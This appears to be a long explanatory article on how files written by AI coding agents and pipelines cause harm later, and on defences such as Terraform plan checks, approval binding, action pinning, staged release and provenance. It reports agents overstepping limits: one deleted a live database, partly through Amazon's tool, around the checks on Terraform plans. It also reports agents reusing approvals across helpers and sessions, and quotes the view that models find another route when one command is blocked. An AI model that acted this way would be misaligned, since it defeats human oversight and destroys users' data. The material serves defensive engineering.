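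The destroy command is easier to catch. Terraform computes a plan for it, as it does for any change, and that plan would have included the live database. A rule against deleting databases would have rejected the plan. The prevent_destroy setting would also have blocked it, because the configuration still declared the database. Auto mode's rule against applying destructive plans covers this too, but Grigorev was running the agent with its checks off.

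Even so, rejecting the plan might not have saved the data. The interrupted run could have created a duplicate database, and the check would then have rejected a correct clean-up too. Someone convinced that only duplicates were left might have overridden the rejection. To avoid that mistake, Grigorev would have had to read which database the plan named.

Checking the Terraform plan could not have covered the agent's earlier deletions, because the agent made those through Amazon's tool instead. Grigorev told Rootly that capable models tend to find another way when someone blocks a single command. For serious systems, he would isolate the agent so that it could reach only a development environment.

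### What a plan leaves out

Some values do not exist until Terraform applies the plan. For example, a cloud provider assigns a new server's ID only when it creates the server. Open Policy Agent's documentation lists unknown values among the limits of checking plans. In its sample plan, it is unknown whether the new server will get a public internet address, so checking the plan could not establish whether the server would break a rule against public servers.

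A carelessly written rule may treat an unknown value as absent. The plan's JSON contains a summary of the expected result, and HashiCorp points out that unknown and absent values look the same in it. A rule that reads only this summary might treat a public address that isn't known yet as absent and pass the plan. It might also raise a false alarm about a missing encryption key that Terraform is about to create. A rule can avoid these errors by also reading the separate part of the plan that marks which values are unknown.

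Provisioners, which copy files or run commands after Terraform creates a resource, are a larger gap. They run either on the new server or on the machine running Terraform. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* warns that Terraform cannot predict what they will do. An older version of HashiCorp's documentation explains that this is because they can in principle take any action. A plan can therefore show that Terraform will create a server but omit everything a script will do there. If the script fails, Terraform by default marks the new server as faulty, then destroys and recreates it at the next apply. HashiCorp recommends trying every alternative before using a provisioner. A team could have its policy check flag any configuration that contains a provisioner for human review.

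A Terraform plan can go out of date if someone merges another change or alters a server by hand before Terraform applies it, so HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again. A policy check has to run on that plan too, unless the pipeline applies the saved plan that reviewers approved. Even a new plan may be incomplete or wrong if the team has told Terraform to skip reading live objects.

### Correct plans from the wrong records

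Both of the DataTalks.Club plans were correct for the state file that Terraform had. One was to create everything in the configuration, because the state file was empty, and the other was to destroy everything recorded in the old state file, in response to a destroy command. Terraform checks only the cloud resources listed in its state file, so when the file was empty it did not look for the hundred or so that already existed.

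A less dramatic mismatch, called infrastructure drift, arises in ordinary work when someone changes a live system without updating its configuration. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, drew on interviews with a large cloud provider to explain why engineers do this. Engineers need to act at once during an outage, want to try many settings quickly when tuning performance, and often turn on extra logging temporarily when debugging. They may never copy these changes back into the configuration.

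Drift can make an agent's harmless edit lead to harm later. Suppose an engineer at the online shop doubles the database's capacity by hand during a sale. A week later, an agent adds a label to a web server and a colleague merges the edit. Terraform detects that the database no longer matches its configuration and plans to halve its capacity. The diff contains only the label, but the plan also lists the database change, so a reviewer who compares the two can catch the problem. Terraform also records detected drift in a separate part of the plan, which a policy check could read.

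This works only for resources that Terraform already manages. If the engineer had created a second database by hand, it would not appear in the plan. Yang and colleagues built NSync, which searches the cloud provider's log of requests for changes made outside Terraform. A model works out from the log what someone changed, and an agent then edits the Terraform files to match.

The researchers tested NSync on 372 drift scenarios in five real Terraform projects, some with more than a thousand resources. Given three attempts, it produced at least one correct update in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a general-purpose Claude agent. On a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. The single-attempt result is the better guide to real use. The researchers could check each attempt against a known answer, but a company with drift could not, so it would not know which of three updates to accept.

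A pipeline later applies NSync's updates, so a wrong update can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. NSync is also designed to keep every manual change. If the engineer had opened the database to the internet by mistake, NSync would add that setting to the configuration, and Terraform would then preserve it.

### Model-written Terraform under two scanners

A valid configuration can still be unsafe. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) asked seven models to write Terraform for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks on Amazon's cloud. Some prompts left security out, some gave general guidelines, and some named the exact checks to pass. Each model produced 510 configurations. The researchers tested whether Terraform accepted each one as valid, then whether it could compute a plan. They ran two scanners on the valid configurations.

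A configuration passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium or higher severity, and passed Checkov if it failed none of the scanner's checks for Amazon's cloud. The table gives results for three commercial models and, of the four smaller open models, the one that was best at writing valid files. The scanner columns cover only the prompts with detailed security instructions.

| Model | Valid | Valid files that produced a plan | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
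|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0.8% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 wrote the most valid files, but they did badly on both scanners, so a team cannot treat successful validation as a security check. The commercial models' results depended heavily on the prompt's instructions. In the main comparison, no model had more than five configurations that passed Trivy when the prompt didn't mention security. Vargas and colleagues tested the models in May 2026 and caution that the results may not hold for later models.

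The Checkov figures make the files look more dangerous than they probably are. Two of the checks that failed most often require event notifications for a storage bucket and a copy of the bucket in another region, and many buckets need neither. Under the benchmark's rule, a single missing notification counts as a failure, just as a public database would. A team that blocked every change with a Checkov finding would stop a lot of harmless work, and developers might learn to ignore the scanner.

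Trivy's results may include false alarms too. GPT-5.4's configurations passed Trivy less often when the model was given detailed security instructions than when it was given general ones. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to more elaborate encrypted logging, which contained references Trivy could not resolve. Some of the configurations that failed may therefore have been safer than the simpler ones that passed. Nobody checked the individual findings by hand, so the benchmark doesn't give a false alarm rate.

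It gives no miss rate either, although some gaps are clear. The scanners read only text, so they cannot detect a flaw that depends on how a system behaves when it runs. They also skipped files that failed validation, which were often the more complex designs where security matters most. Every task was to create new infrastructure, so none tested whether a scanner would catch an agent deleting or replacing something that already held data.

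Scanners can still help an agent correct its work. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the findings and asked for one revision, 61.4% of its valid revised files passed Trivy, compared with 17.7% of its valid original files. Problems that only Checkov found were harder to fix, because they often required new resources or a different design.

### Files that have no plan

Terraform can list its changes in advance because its configuration describes an end result, and the tool works out the steps. Most other artifacts that agents leave behind can't be previewed this way. A workflow file, git hook, editor task or install script is a series of commands, and in general the only way to find out everything it will do is to run it. A scheduled job has the same problem, and the system around it may have changed by the time it runs. The effect of an instruction file such as AGENTS.md depends on how a later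 model interprets the text.

A team can try a test run of these files in an isolated copy, as Caper does with commands, or scan their text. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned the configuration of coding agents in 3,171 public repositories. Of these, 2,660 were working setups that combined several kinds of file, such as instructions, hooks and lists of tool servers (external programs that give an agent more tools).

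The scan found at least one security exposure in 15.4% of the setups. The most common, in 9.8%, was a tool server listed without a fixed version, so the agent's computer may later download different code even if the file hasn't changed. Other setups approved a broad class of commands in advance, either in the agent's settings (2.5%) or in a skill (3.8%), a reusable set of instructions for a particular task. An exposure does not mean that an incident occurred, and some of these permissions were probably deliberate.

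Kapner and colleagues also report an error in their scanner. It had treated permission to use a common file-search command as permission to run any program, because the command can start other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, permission to use the command does not cover using it that way, so the researchers withdrew 62 findings. They had already checked the scanner with a second program, but the same team had written both, and both contained the mistake.

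False alarms were far more common when a rule had to relate one file to another:

| Type of alert | Alerts examined | Accepted as a real problem |
|---|---|---|
| Differences and gaps that need context to judge | 141 | 53 |
| References to files that don't exist | 112 | 70 |
| Possible leaks of credentials through connected components | 6 | 0 |

Models or automated tools made the judgements in the first two rows, so those numbers are rough. The agent was supposed to create many of the missing files later. All six leak alerts had innocent explanations. In five, a component was using a key with the service that had issued it, and in the sixth, code that counted tokens looked like code that handled credentials.

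Deferred harm often depends on how files work together. A setting may be safe until a workflow passes it to a script with production credentials. The scanner's rules that examined one file at a time could not detect such a combination, though they were more reliable than the rules that examined several files together. Kapner and colleagues did not review the configurations that the scanner cleared, so the number of dangerous ones it missed is unknown.

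## Tying an approval to what actually runs

A team can review a change, check its plan and approve the run, and still run something else. Suppose the online shop requires an engineer to approve deploy.yml, the workflow that applies its Terraform files. An engineer approves it, and the approval record stores the file's path and digest. The next day, an agent deletes the database's lines from one of the Terraform files. Before the run, a checker recomputes the digest of deploy.yml. It still matches because that file hasn't changed, so the run starts and Terraform destroys the database.

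This can happen whenever files can change between the approval and the run. Hossen gives the example of a job that fetches the newest version of a branch after the reviewer has given approval. Another example is a standing approval, such as a rule that lets an agent repeat a command for weeks without asking. In the two agent runtimes that Hossen studied, standing approvals match the text of the command and aren't tied to any files.

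### What an approval has to cover

Hossen uses "entrypoint" to mean the file that someone approves. The authority set contains the entrypoint and every other repository file that the run is configured to read, such as the scripts a workflow calls and the modules Terraform loads. A particular run may not read all of these files.

An approval's binding is sound if it covers the whole authority set, including every directory that a tool loads in full. A checker can then detect any edit, deletion or addition that affects what the run reads, which keeps unapproved content out of the run. A binding is exact if it covers the authority set and nothing else, so people don't have to approve again after an irrelevant edit.

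One digest can cover many files. To compute it, a checker

1. sorts the files by path;
2. writes each path next to that file's own digest;
3. computes the digest of the resulting list.

For a directory, the list includes the name and digest of every file inside, so adding a file changes the result too.

Suppose the shop's repository contains only deploy.yml, a directory with two Terraform files, and a README. The run reads everything except the README. The table shows what happens to four kinds of approval after later changes.

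| What the approval binds | Edit to a Terraform file | New file in the Terraform directory | Edit to the README | Sound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deploy.yml | Approval stands | Approval stands | Approval stands | No | No |
| deploy.yml and the Terraform directory | Approval ends | Approval ends | Approval stands | Yes | Yes |
| A manifest that lists both | Approval ends | Approval ends | Approval stands | Yes | Yes |
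| The whole commit | Approval ends | Approval ends | Approval ends | Yes | No |

A manifest is a file that lists other files or directories with their digests. The approval stores only the manifest's digest, and the checker verifies the manifest first and then everything it lists. Because the manifest is in the repository, reviewers can read it and notice missing entries.

Tying an approval to a whole commit is the simplest sound choice, and Hossen recommends it wherever a run can use exactly the approved commit. It doesn't suit a standing approval, which would end at the next commit even if that commit only corrected the README.

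These bindings cover only the repository, so the shop's state file could change after the approval without affecting any digest. The executor also has to run the same copy of the files that the checker verified, or someone could still change them between the check and the run.

### How often the other files change

To measure the gap, Hossen searched GitHub for files that hand part of their work to other files, then traced the authority sets of 30 candidates. The tracing was difficult even by hand. The audit confirmed 8 of the initial sets, corrected 12 and excluded 10, including 7 that Hossen could not complete. The remaining 20 sets, each from a different repository, contained between 2 and 44 files, with a median of 5.

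Hossen then went through up to 500 commits in each repository, 5,251 in total. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the entrypoint untouched. These counts show what each kind of standing approval would have cost and missed:

| What the approval binds | Commits that would end it | Commits it would miss that changed the authority set |
|---|---|---|
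| Text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| Entrypoint | 246 | 296 |
| Authority set | 542 | 0 |
| Whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

Tying approval to the authority set would have required a new approval at about one commit in ten. The rate varied a lot by file type. Policy rules changed in 20 of 1,034 commits, while reusable workflow steps and the files they rely on changed in 131 of 277.

Hossen chose cases in which the entrypoint relies on other files, so the 54.6% is not an estimate for repositories in general. One repository that deploys with Terraform contributed 130 of the 296 commits, and the share falls to 43.6% without it. All 296 commits were ordinary development, and a corrected comment counts as much as a new permission. The figures are therefore better evidence that single-file approvals often go out of date than that the later changes do harm. In three demonstrations on local copies, a check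 on the approved file alone accepted a later edit to another file, but a check on the authority set rejected it.

### Asking an agent which files matter

A coding agent is one candidate for listing the authority set, because it has already read the repository and often writes the description that its user approves. Hossen tested this in June 2026 with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent did four tasks eight times each, and one of the tasks needed only a single file. Hossen asked for an approval record with one digest covering all the files the run depended on. Hossen excluded two records because the agent had found a reference list, which left 62.

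The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of the 62 records. In 59, the digest covered every file that Hossen's audit identified, but only 24 matched the audited set exactly. Most of the others included extra files, usually because the agent bound a whole directory. For one task, the tool loads the whole directory. If the audited set included all of that directory, 40 records would match exactly.

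The 16 runs on a Terraform deployment produced five different file sets from the same files and prompt. Codex bound the 43 audited files every time. Claude Code produced four different sets in eight runs, and two of its records left out all 42 Terraform files. A checker that enforced either record would accept any later change to the infrastructure.

The incomplete records looked just like the complete ones, because each contained only a label and a valid digest. Listing the files would let a checker recompute the digest but not confirm that the list was complete. Newer models may choose files more consistently, but the record alone wouldn't show whether they do.

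The agents also could not reliably tell when one file was enough. In a separate test, Hossen let them flag tasks that depended on several files. They flagged the task in 44 of 48 runs where it did depend on several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs where one file was enough.

Hossen therefore recommends that the checker compute the digest itself and take the file set from a source it can verify. A saved Terraform plan can serve as that source because it contains the configuration it came from. A team can also keep a reviewed manifest or bind whole directories. A directory rule is easy to maintain but can miss files stored elsewhere. In two of the three tasks that needed several files, one relevant file was outside the main directories. The agent's list is still useful as a proposal to compare with these sources.

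### An approval token

An approval also has to apply to the right agent and session. *Approval Laundering* proposes a token that ties each approval to the person who gave it, the agent, its session, the tool, the arguments, the scope of the permission and an expiry time. A separate program combines these details with a secret key, so nobody without the key can forge a token. Before each covered tool call, the program checks that a valid token matches the call.

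The token would have prevented two kinds of failure in recorded sessions from one coding agent, which the researcher replayed. In 18 of 19 runs, a helper agent had used an approval given to the main agent, and the token would have blocked all 18. It would also have blocked all 20 runs in which an agent used an approval from an earlier session, although the test only simulated the earlier session. Six further live runs had the same result, but none of them finished its task after the refusal. The study didn't test whether the token could let legitimate handovers through.

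The token did little to stop approved commands from starting other code that did more than the command's text described, which happened in 29 of 40 runs without the token and 28 of 40 with it. The agent, session, tool and permission all matched, so the token didn't block these commands. The test environments were designed to produce these failures, so the rates don't show how common such failures are in practice.

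Binding the authority set would help in some of these cases, but only if the extra code had changed since the approval. If a project's hook already did something unexpected when the user approved the command, every digest would match. The user would have approved those files without knowing what they do, and the only way to find out would be to read the hook or observe its effects.

### When a trusted name changes its contents

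The code that a workflow runs can change even when no file in the repository does. Many workflow steps use actions, which are reusable extensions that other people publish on GitHub. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag, such as v4, that the action's owner attaches to a commit. The owner can later move the tag to a different commit.

In March 2025, an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a popular GitHub action that lists the files changed in a pull request. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker moved the tags from v1 through v45.0.7 to a single malicious commit on March 14 and 15. Workflows that used those tags then ran the new code, which wrote their secrets to the run logs. Anyone could read the logs of public repositories. More than 23,000 repositories were affected, according to a copy of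 GitHub's advisory on Ecosyste.ms.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in its alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) that the secrets included access keys and private encryption keys. It also said the attacker may have got in through another compromised action.

People carried out this attack. A reviewer would have seen no fault in the workflows that used the action. If a project had approved its workflow in February, the file's digest would still have matched in March. Binding the authority set or the project's own commit wouldn't have helped either, since both cover only the tag's name. Hossen leaves actions from outside the repository to other controls, including build attestations, which are signed records of how software was made.

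Tags move often enough to matter even without an attacker. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of public repositories and found 10.2 million altered tags in about 189,000 repositories, or 0.41% of those it could compare. About 626,000 of the alterations were moves, and 68% of the moves changed the files. Some were probably corrections to a faulty release.

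The usual defence is to pin the action to a commit, which means replacing the tag with the commit's full ID. Git computes the ID from the commit's contents, so nobody can attach the same ID to different code. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) reports that GitHub's guidance describes this as the only way to use an action as an unchanging release. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that only 6.3% of 382 sampled workflows pinned at least one action to a commit.

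Pinning an action does not always pin the other actions it calls. A later attack compromised two actions for Trivy, the scanner that Vargas and colleagues used, and one of these actions called the other. According to an advisory reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy*, some users had pinned the outer action to an old, safe commit, but it could still load a malicious version of the inner action because it referred to that action by a tag. Users of one tagged release were safe because GitHub had locked that release against changes.

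In October 2026, GitHub introduced lockfiles, a more complete form of pinning that records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including nested actions. The workflow can keep its readable tags while GitHub runs the recorded commits. The feature is available to most customers, and administrators can require a lockfile (GitHub, 2026). A lockfile doesn't make an action safe, and GitHub (2026) advises users to review each action before locking it.

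Pinning also prevents workflows from receiving improvements automatically. When GitHub made its own checkout action safer in June 2026, workflows that followed a supported major version received the change automatically, while those pinned to a commit needed an update. A project may have to pin the same action in several places. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) describes a maintainer who pins an action on the default branch but leaves the old tag on a branch for an earlier release, so a run from that branch is still exposed.

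### Approving runs that agents trigger

GitHub can also ask a person to approve a run as a whole. In April 2025, it introduced a preview of an approval requirement for workflows that the Copilot agent triggers. Anyone with write access could approve the run, as could a program whose access token had the right permission. GitHub deletes runs that nobody approves within 30 days.

This nearly ties the approval to a whole commit, because each run is linked to the commit that triggered it. But the approval covers what runs only if the job fetches that commit. Hossen notes that some workflows wait for a review and then fetch a branch by name, so they run whatever the branch contains when they fetch it.

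In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators turn off the requirement that a person approve Actions workflows before they run on the Copilot coding agent's code. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for approval delays finding out whether the code passes its tests. If an agent needed six attempts to fix a bug, and a person took 20 minutes to approve each test run, the approvals would add two hours to the task.

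Blocking runs entirely can also be unsafe. Pull requests from github-actions[bot], GitHub's automation account, previously couldn't run workflows. That kept generated code away from secrets, but people could accidentally merge an untested change. In June 2026, GitHub began letting these workflows run after a person approves them (*Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*).

In July, GitHub added a check that depends on what a run looks like, not on who started it. Attackers had been using stolen accounts to push workflows that steal credentials. When GitHub identifies a run in a public repository as potentially malicious, it now holds the run until a collaborator with write access approves it while signed in to the website (GitHub, 2026). A stolen access token is not enough to approve the run. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository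 Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) points out that GitHub hasn't disclosed its detection signals or expected false alarm rate. This makes it hard to judge how many attacks the check will catch or how often maintainers will have to review harmless runs.

A check for malicious workflows is also unlikely to stop an agent's honest mistake. The shop's workflow would look normal on the day it deleted the database, because the deleted lines were in a different file.

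Teams can avoid much of the delay by treating tests and deployments differently. A test that has no secrets and only a read-only token can do little damage, so it can start at once. A job with production credentials can wait for a person to approve it. GitHub already treats pull requests from forks roughly this way. This approach works only if the project keeps its secrets out of the test job, but some tests need real credentials to be useful.

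Another approach is to wait a fixed time before accepting new code, in the hope that someone finds a problem first. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days before opening a pull request for a new version. Some developers objected that no single waiting time suits every case. Others argued that a delay gives scanners time to work and doesn't depend on recognising a new attack.

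The tj-actions compromise lasted two days at most, so a project that pinned its actions and waited three days before taking updates would probably have avoided it, but would also have received urgent security fixes three days late. Waiting is less useful for files an agent writes, because nobody outside the company is using them and could report a fault.

### Limiting what a run can damage

If a reviewer approves a bad change, a checker that only confirms the change matches what was approved will let it run. A company can still limit the damage by restricting what the system that runs the files can do, whatever the files contain.

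The most general limit is to give each run only the permissions it needs. The online shop's everyday pipeline, for example, could use credentials that can't delete databases. Planned removals could use separate credentials that an engineer releases for one run at a time. Narrow permissions would also have helped in the tj-actions case, because a job without cloud credentials can't leak them.

GitHub acknowledged in its March 2026 roadmap (GitHub (2026)) that projects could assign secrets only to a whole repository or organisation, which made them difficult to use safely. It planned to let projects tie a secret to a particular branch or workflow, so that a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive it. That would protect against edits to the workflow file, but a changed Terraform file would still run with the credentials of the unchanged workflow that loads it, so projects also need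 to limit what those credentials can do.

Permissions are hard to narrow when the normal job requires a dangerous one. The kitchen supplier's pipeline manages who can read the sales bucket, so it needs the permission that exposed the bank details. The company could forbid the pipeline from granting access to groups with outside members, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand.

Deletion protection, one of the safeguards that Grigorev added, covers a smaller set of accidents. The cloud provider refuses to delete a resource with this setting on until someone turns it off. Unlike Terraform's prevent_destroy, it still works if an agent removes every line about the database from the repository. The protection is weaker if the pipeline's credentials can turn it off, because an agent could write one change that disables it and another that deletes the database. It also doesn't stop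 a faulty script from emptying the database's tables.

### Cloudflare's regularly generated file

Staged release means applying a change to a small part of a system first, checking for problems, and then extending it to the rest. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its outage on November 18, 2025 is good evidence of what can happen without staged release. Visitors to many of those websites got error pages for about three hours.

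The cause was a configuration file that a database query generated every five minutes. The file listed the traits that a machine learning model uses to tell bots from people, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) describes how the failure developed:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database so that users could list more of its tables.
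2. The query named the table it wanted but not which of the system's internal databases to look in, so it began to return duplicate entries.
3. The file normally held about 60 traits, but the new versions had more than 200, the limit in the software that read it.
4. That software crashed when it loaded the file, and it was also the software that handled customers' traffic.

Engineers were still updating the database one part at a time, so some queries produced a good file and others a bad one. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which led the team to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped generating new files and sent out an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal by 17:06.

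No AI agent was involved, but the case otherwise fits the definition of deferred harm. A query wrote the file, other machines loaded it with their own permissions, and the damage occurred when they loaded it. Reviewing each file would have been impractical, since the query produced 288 a day. Binding an approval to the file's contents wouldn't have helped, because the contents were supposed to change. A reviewer could have looked at the permission change, but its diff would not have contained the file or the 200-trait limit.

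Cloudflare already had a staged process for releasing software. It sent each new version first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans, and it could automatically reverse the release if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped this process. On December 5, another configuration change reached the whole network at once and disrupted 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies instant worldwide deployment as the main thing the two outages had in common.

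By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged release to configuration changes, with automatic checks and rollback. A machine that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good version or, if it doesn't have one, lets traffic through without the feature that uses the file. Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure.

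That expectation is plausible because the bad file caused obvious errors within minutes. But it is the company's own prediction about a failure it has studied closely, and the fallback to an old file might have prevented the outage even without a staged release. The outages are stronger evidence against sending configuration everywhere at once than of how much harm staged release prevents.

Staged release also delays urgent changes. The December change was part of an effort to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and testing it on a small group first would have left the other customers exposed during the test. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs near-instant deployment, even though the ability is useful.

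For an agent's files, staging works best when a fault shows up quickly and someone can reverse it. A wrong setting on one of a hundred web servers meets both conditions. The kitchen supplier's change would have passed every health check, because the bucket worked normally while 200 resellers had access to it. The online shop has only one database of orders, so it can't test the deletion on 1% of customers first.

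## Recording where a file came from

Narrow permissions and staged release limit damage no matter who wrote the file. After a harmful run, a team also has to find out where the file came from and whether other files share its origin. Provenance can help, but people use the word for three different kinds of record.

Suppose the online shop asks an agent for a script that clears abandoned shopping carts every night. The agent adapts an example from a public forum, and a developer commits the result under their own name. A pipeline then packages the script into a release and installs it on the shop's server.

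| Record | What it holds | For the shop's script |
|---|---|---|
| Build provenance | The source and process that produced a package | The commit and the pipeline run |
| Authorship | The person or agent that wrote the file | The developer, and the agent if anyone recorded it |
| Inputs | What the agent had read when it wrote the file | The developer's request and the forum page |

### Signed statements about a build

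An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software. Many tools use a format from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has three main parts:

- The subject gives the digest of each file that the statement describes.
- The predicate type identifies the kind of statement, such as build provenance or a code review.
- The predicate holds the details, such as the source repository and the build settings.

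The signer signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change to it. The digest ties the statement to one exact file, so nobody can attach the statement to a different file.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts and pronounced "salsa", is an industry specification that grades how well a project protects its software against tampering. SLSA's *Build: Track Basics* sets out the levels for builds:

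| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

Terraform files and workflows usually run straight from the repository, so there is no build to record. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 of the specification, which added separate levels for source code. Level 1 requires version control. At level 2, the hosting service preserves the history and records who changed a branch, when, and under which rules. Level 3 requires the service to enforce the organisation's own rules, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change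 on a protected branch.

Because a trusted person has to be human, honestly labeling work as an agent's adds a review. Two people have to review work that the agent uploads under its own account. If a developer uploads the same work under their own account, the developer counts as one of the two people and needs only one colleague's approval.

An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates packages, from review. SLSA requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent might meet this definition, because a company can control its account and program. But a web page that the agent reads can also influence what it writes, and the definition doesn't mention the text that a robot reads.

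### What a verifier checks

Provenance has no effect unless someone inspects it. Following SLSA's *Build: Verifying artifacts*, the shop's server could run these checks before it installs the release with the cart script:

1. Check the statement's signature against a list of build services that the shop trusts.
2. Recompute the release's digest and compare it with the one in the statement.
3. Confirm that the statement is build provenance, and look up the highest level to which the shop trusts that service.
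4. Compare the source repository, the type of build and its settings with the values the shop expects, and reject any setting it doesn't recognise.
5. Optionally, check the provenance of the packages that the release depends on.

The signature and digest checks would catch a release that someone had swapped or altered after the build. Comparing the repository and settings with the expected ones would catch a genuine build made from the wrong repository, such as an attacker's fork, or with the wrong settings.

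A package's producer can publish the expected values, or the verifier can take them from the first version it receives and raise an alert when a later version's values differ. The second method is easy to set up, but if the first version came from the wrong repository, later versions from that repository will pass too.

If every check succeeds, the shop can conclude that a trusted service built this exact release from the shop's repository with the expected settings, but not that the script works properly. If a wrong condition in the script also matches paid orders, the release will still pass, and those orders will disappear that night. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality, and a package's SLSA level doesn't extend to its dependencies.

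### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Past attacks on software supply chains show which kinds of tampering recording a file's origin would catch. In an attack discovered in 2020, attackers got into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software. According to SLSA, they installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build.

Provenance would have shown the correct repository and build service, because the company's own system did build the software from the company's source. It would not have shown what the implant added. Stricter isolation would have made it harder for the attackers to forge provenance or stay in the system from one build to the next. But even level 3 assumes that the build service is sound, and an attacker who controls the service can make it sign false statements.

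An independent rebuild is a better test for this kind of attack. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same bytes, anyone can rebuild the software on other machines and compare digests. The SolarWinds release would not have matched a clean rebuild.

In 2024, a contributor who had gained a maintainer's rights to XZ Utils, a package that many Linux systems include, published releases containing a backdoor. The contributor had prepared the release archives by hand. They contained a build script that differed from the public source, and the script activated code hidden among the project's test files.

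A verifier that accepted only archives built by a trusted service from the public repository would have rejected these. The contributor could then have committed the altered script to the repository, and later releases would have had valid provenance. But the script would have been in a public diff, where other developers could have noticed it. SLSA similarly says that provenance doesn't stop dishonest producers but can force them to put harmful code where others can see it. However, the hidden test files were already public, and reviewers had missed them.

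Provenance works best when an attacker has to publish from outside the normal pipeline. The AutoDoc Security Notes post *Last week I told you to check provenance* gives the example of Axios, an npm package. An attacker with a stolen token published malicious versions by hand. Those versions lacked the provenance that genuine releases carry, so a check that required it would have rejected them.

*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists stolen credentials and phishing among the root causes, so this protection would be useful in practice. The survey also includes polyfill.io, where the attacker bought the project's domain and GitHub organisation. A verifier that expected builds from that organisation would have accepted the attacker's builds.

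### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of open-source web development libraries. All 84 versions had valid, signed provenance. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces an account of the attack by Tanner Linsley of TanStack.

The attacker opened a pull request, and a misconfigured workflow ran the submitted code with more access than it should have had. That code altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's workflows share to save time. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The release workflow started, loaded the altered files, and ran code that used the workflow's identity to publish the malicious packages. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that nobody had modified the release workflow itself.

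This sequence has the same parts as deferred harm, although a person was behind it. The cached files were the artifact, the release workflow was the executor and the merge was the trigger. A reviewer of the merged fix would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful files were in the cache.

The provenance was accurate and named the correct repository, workflow and branch, but the build had run code that the maintainers never intended to run. SLSA (2026) concedes that checking for the expected build service would not have helped, and that no rule applied to these attestations could have made up for the compromised build.

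Several reports described the packages as having level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disputes this and puts npm's built-in provenance at level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. It argues that a level 3 service would have blocked the attack, because level 3 requires the service to stop one build from planting false entries in another build's cache. The project has an interest in defending its specification, but the cache rule does cover the attack. The dispute shows that users can't treat a valid signature as proof of a particular level.

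To reach level 3 on GitHub, a project currently has to build through a shared workflow instead of writing its own. Individual developers then have less influence over the build and whoever controls the shared workflow has more, so users have to place more trust in whoever controls it.

A simpler check, an alert for any package published by a failed release run, would have caught the TanStack attack. The malicious code broke the project's tests, so both release runs failed, but new packages were still published during them. An alert could have gone off within minutes. TanStack didn't have one, and an outside researcher reported the attack after about 20 minutes. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

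Linsley also points out that npm did not require anyone to review each release. Once TanStack had authorised the workflow to publish, any code that ran inside it could publish packages. Provenance recorded which workflow published the packages, but no person had approved their contents.

### Who or what wrote the file

Build provenance can link a release to a commit, but the author name on that commit is weak evidence of who wrote it, because Git lets users enter any name and email address. In the TanStack attack, the malicious commit had an invented author called "claude", with an email address unconnected to Anthropic's model. An investigator who trusted the name would have wrongly blamed an AI agent for a commit that a person made.

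*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) lists four signs that agents may leave in git's records when they identify themselves: an account name, an email address, an author name, and a trailer. A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as one that credits Claude as co-author. These signs are easy to search for, and the study used them to find 6,699 repositories with commits by AI tools.

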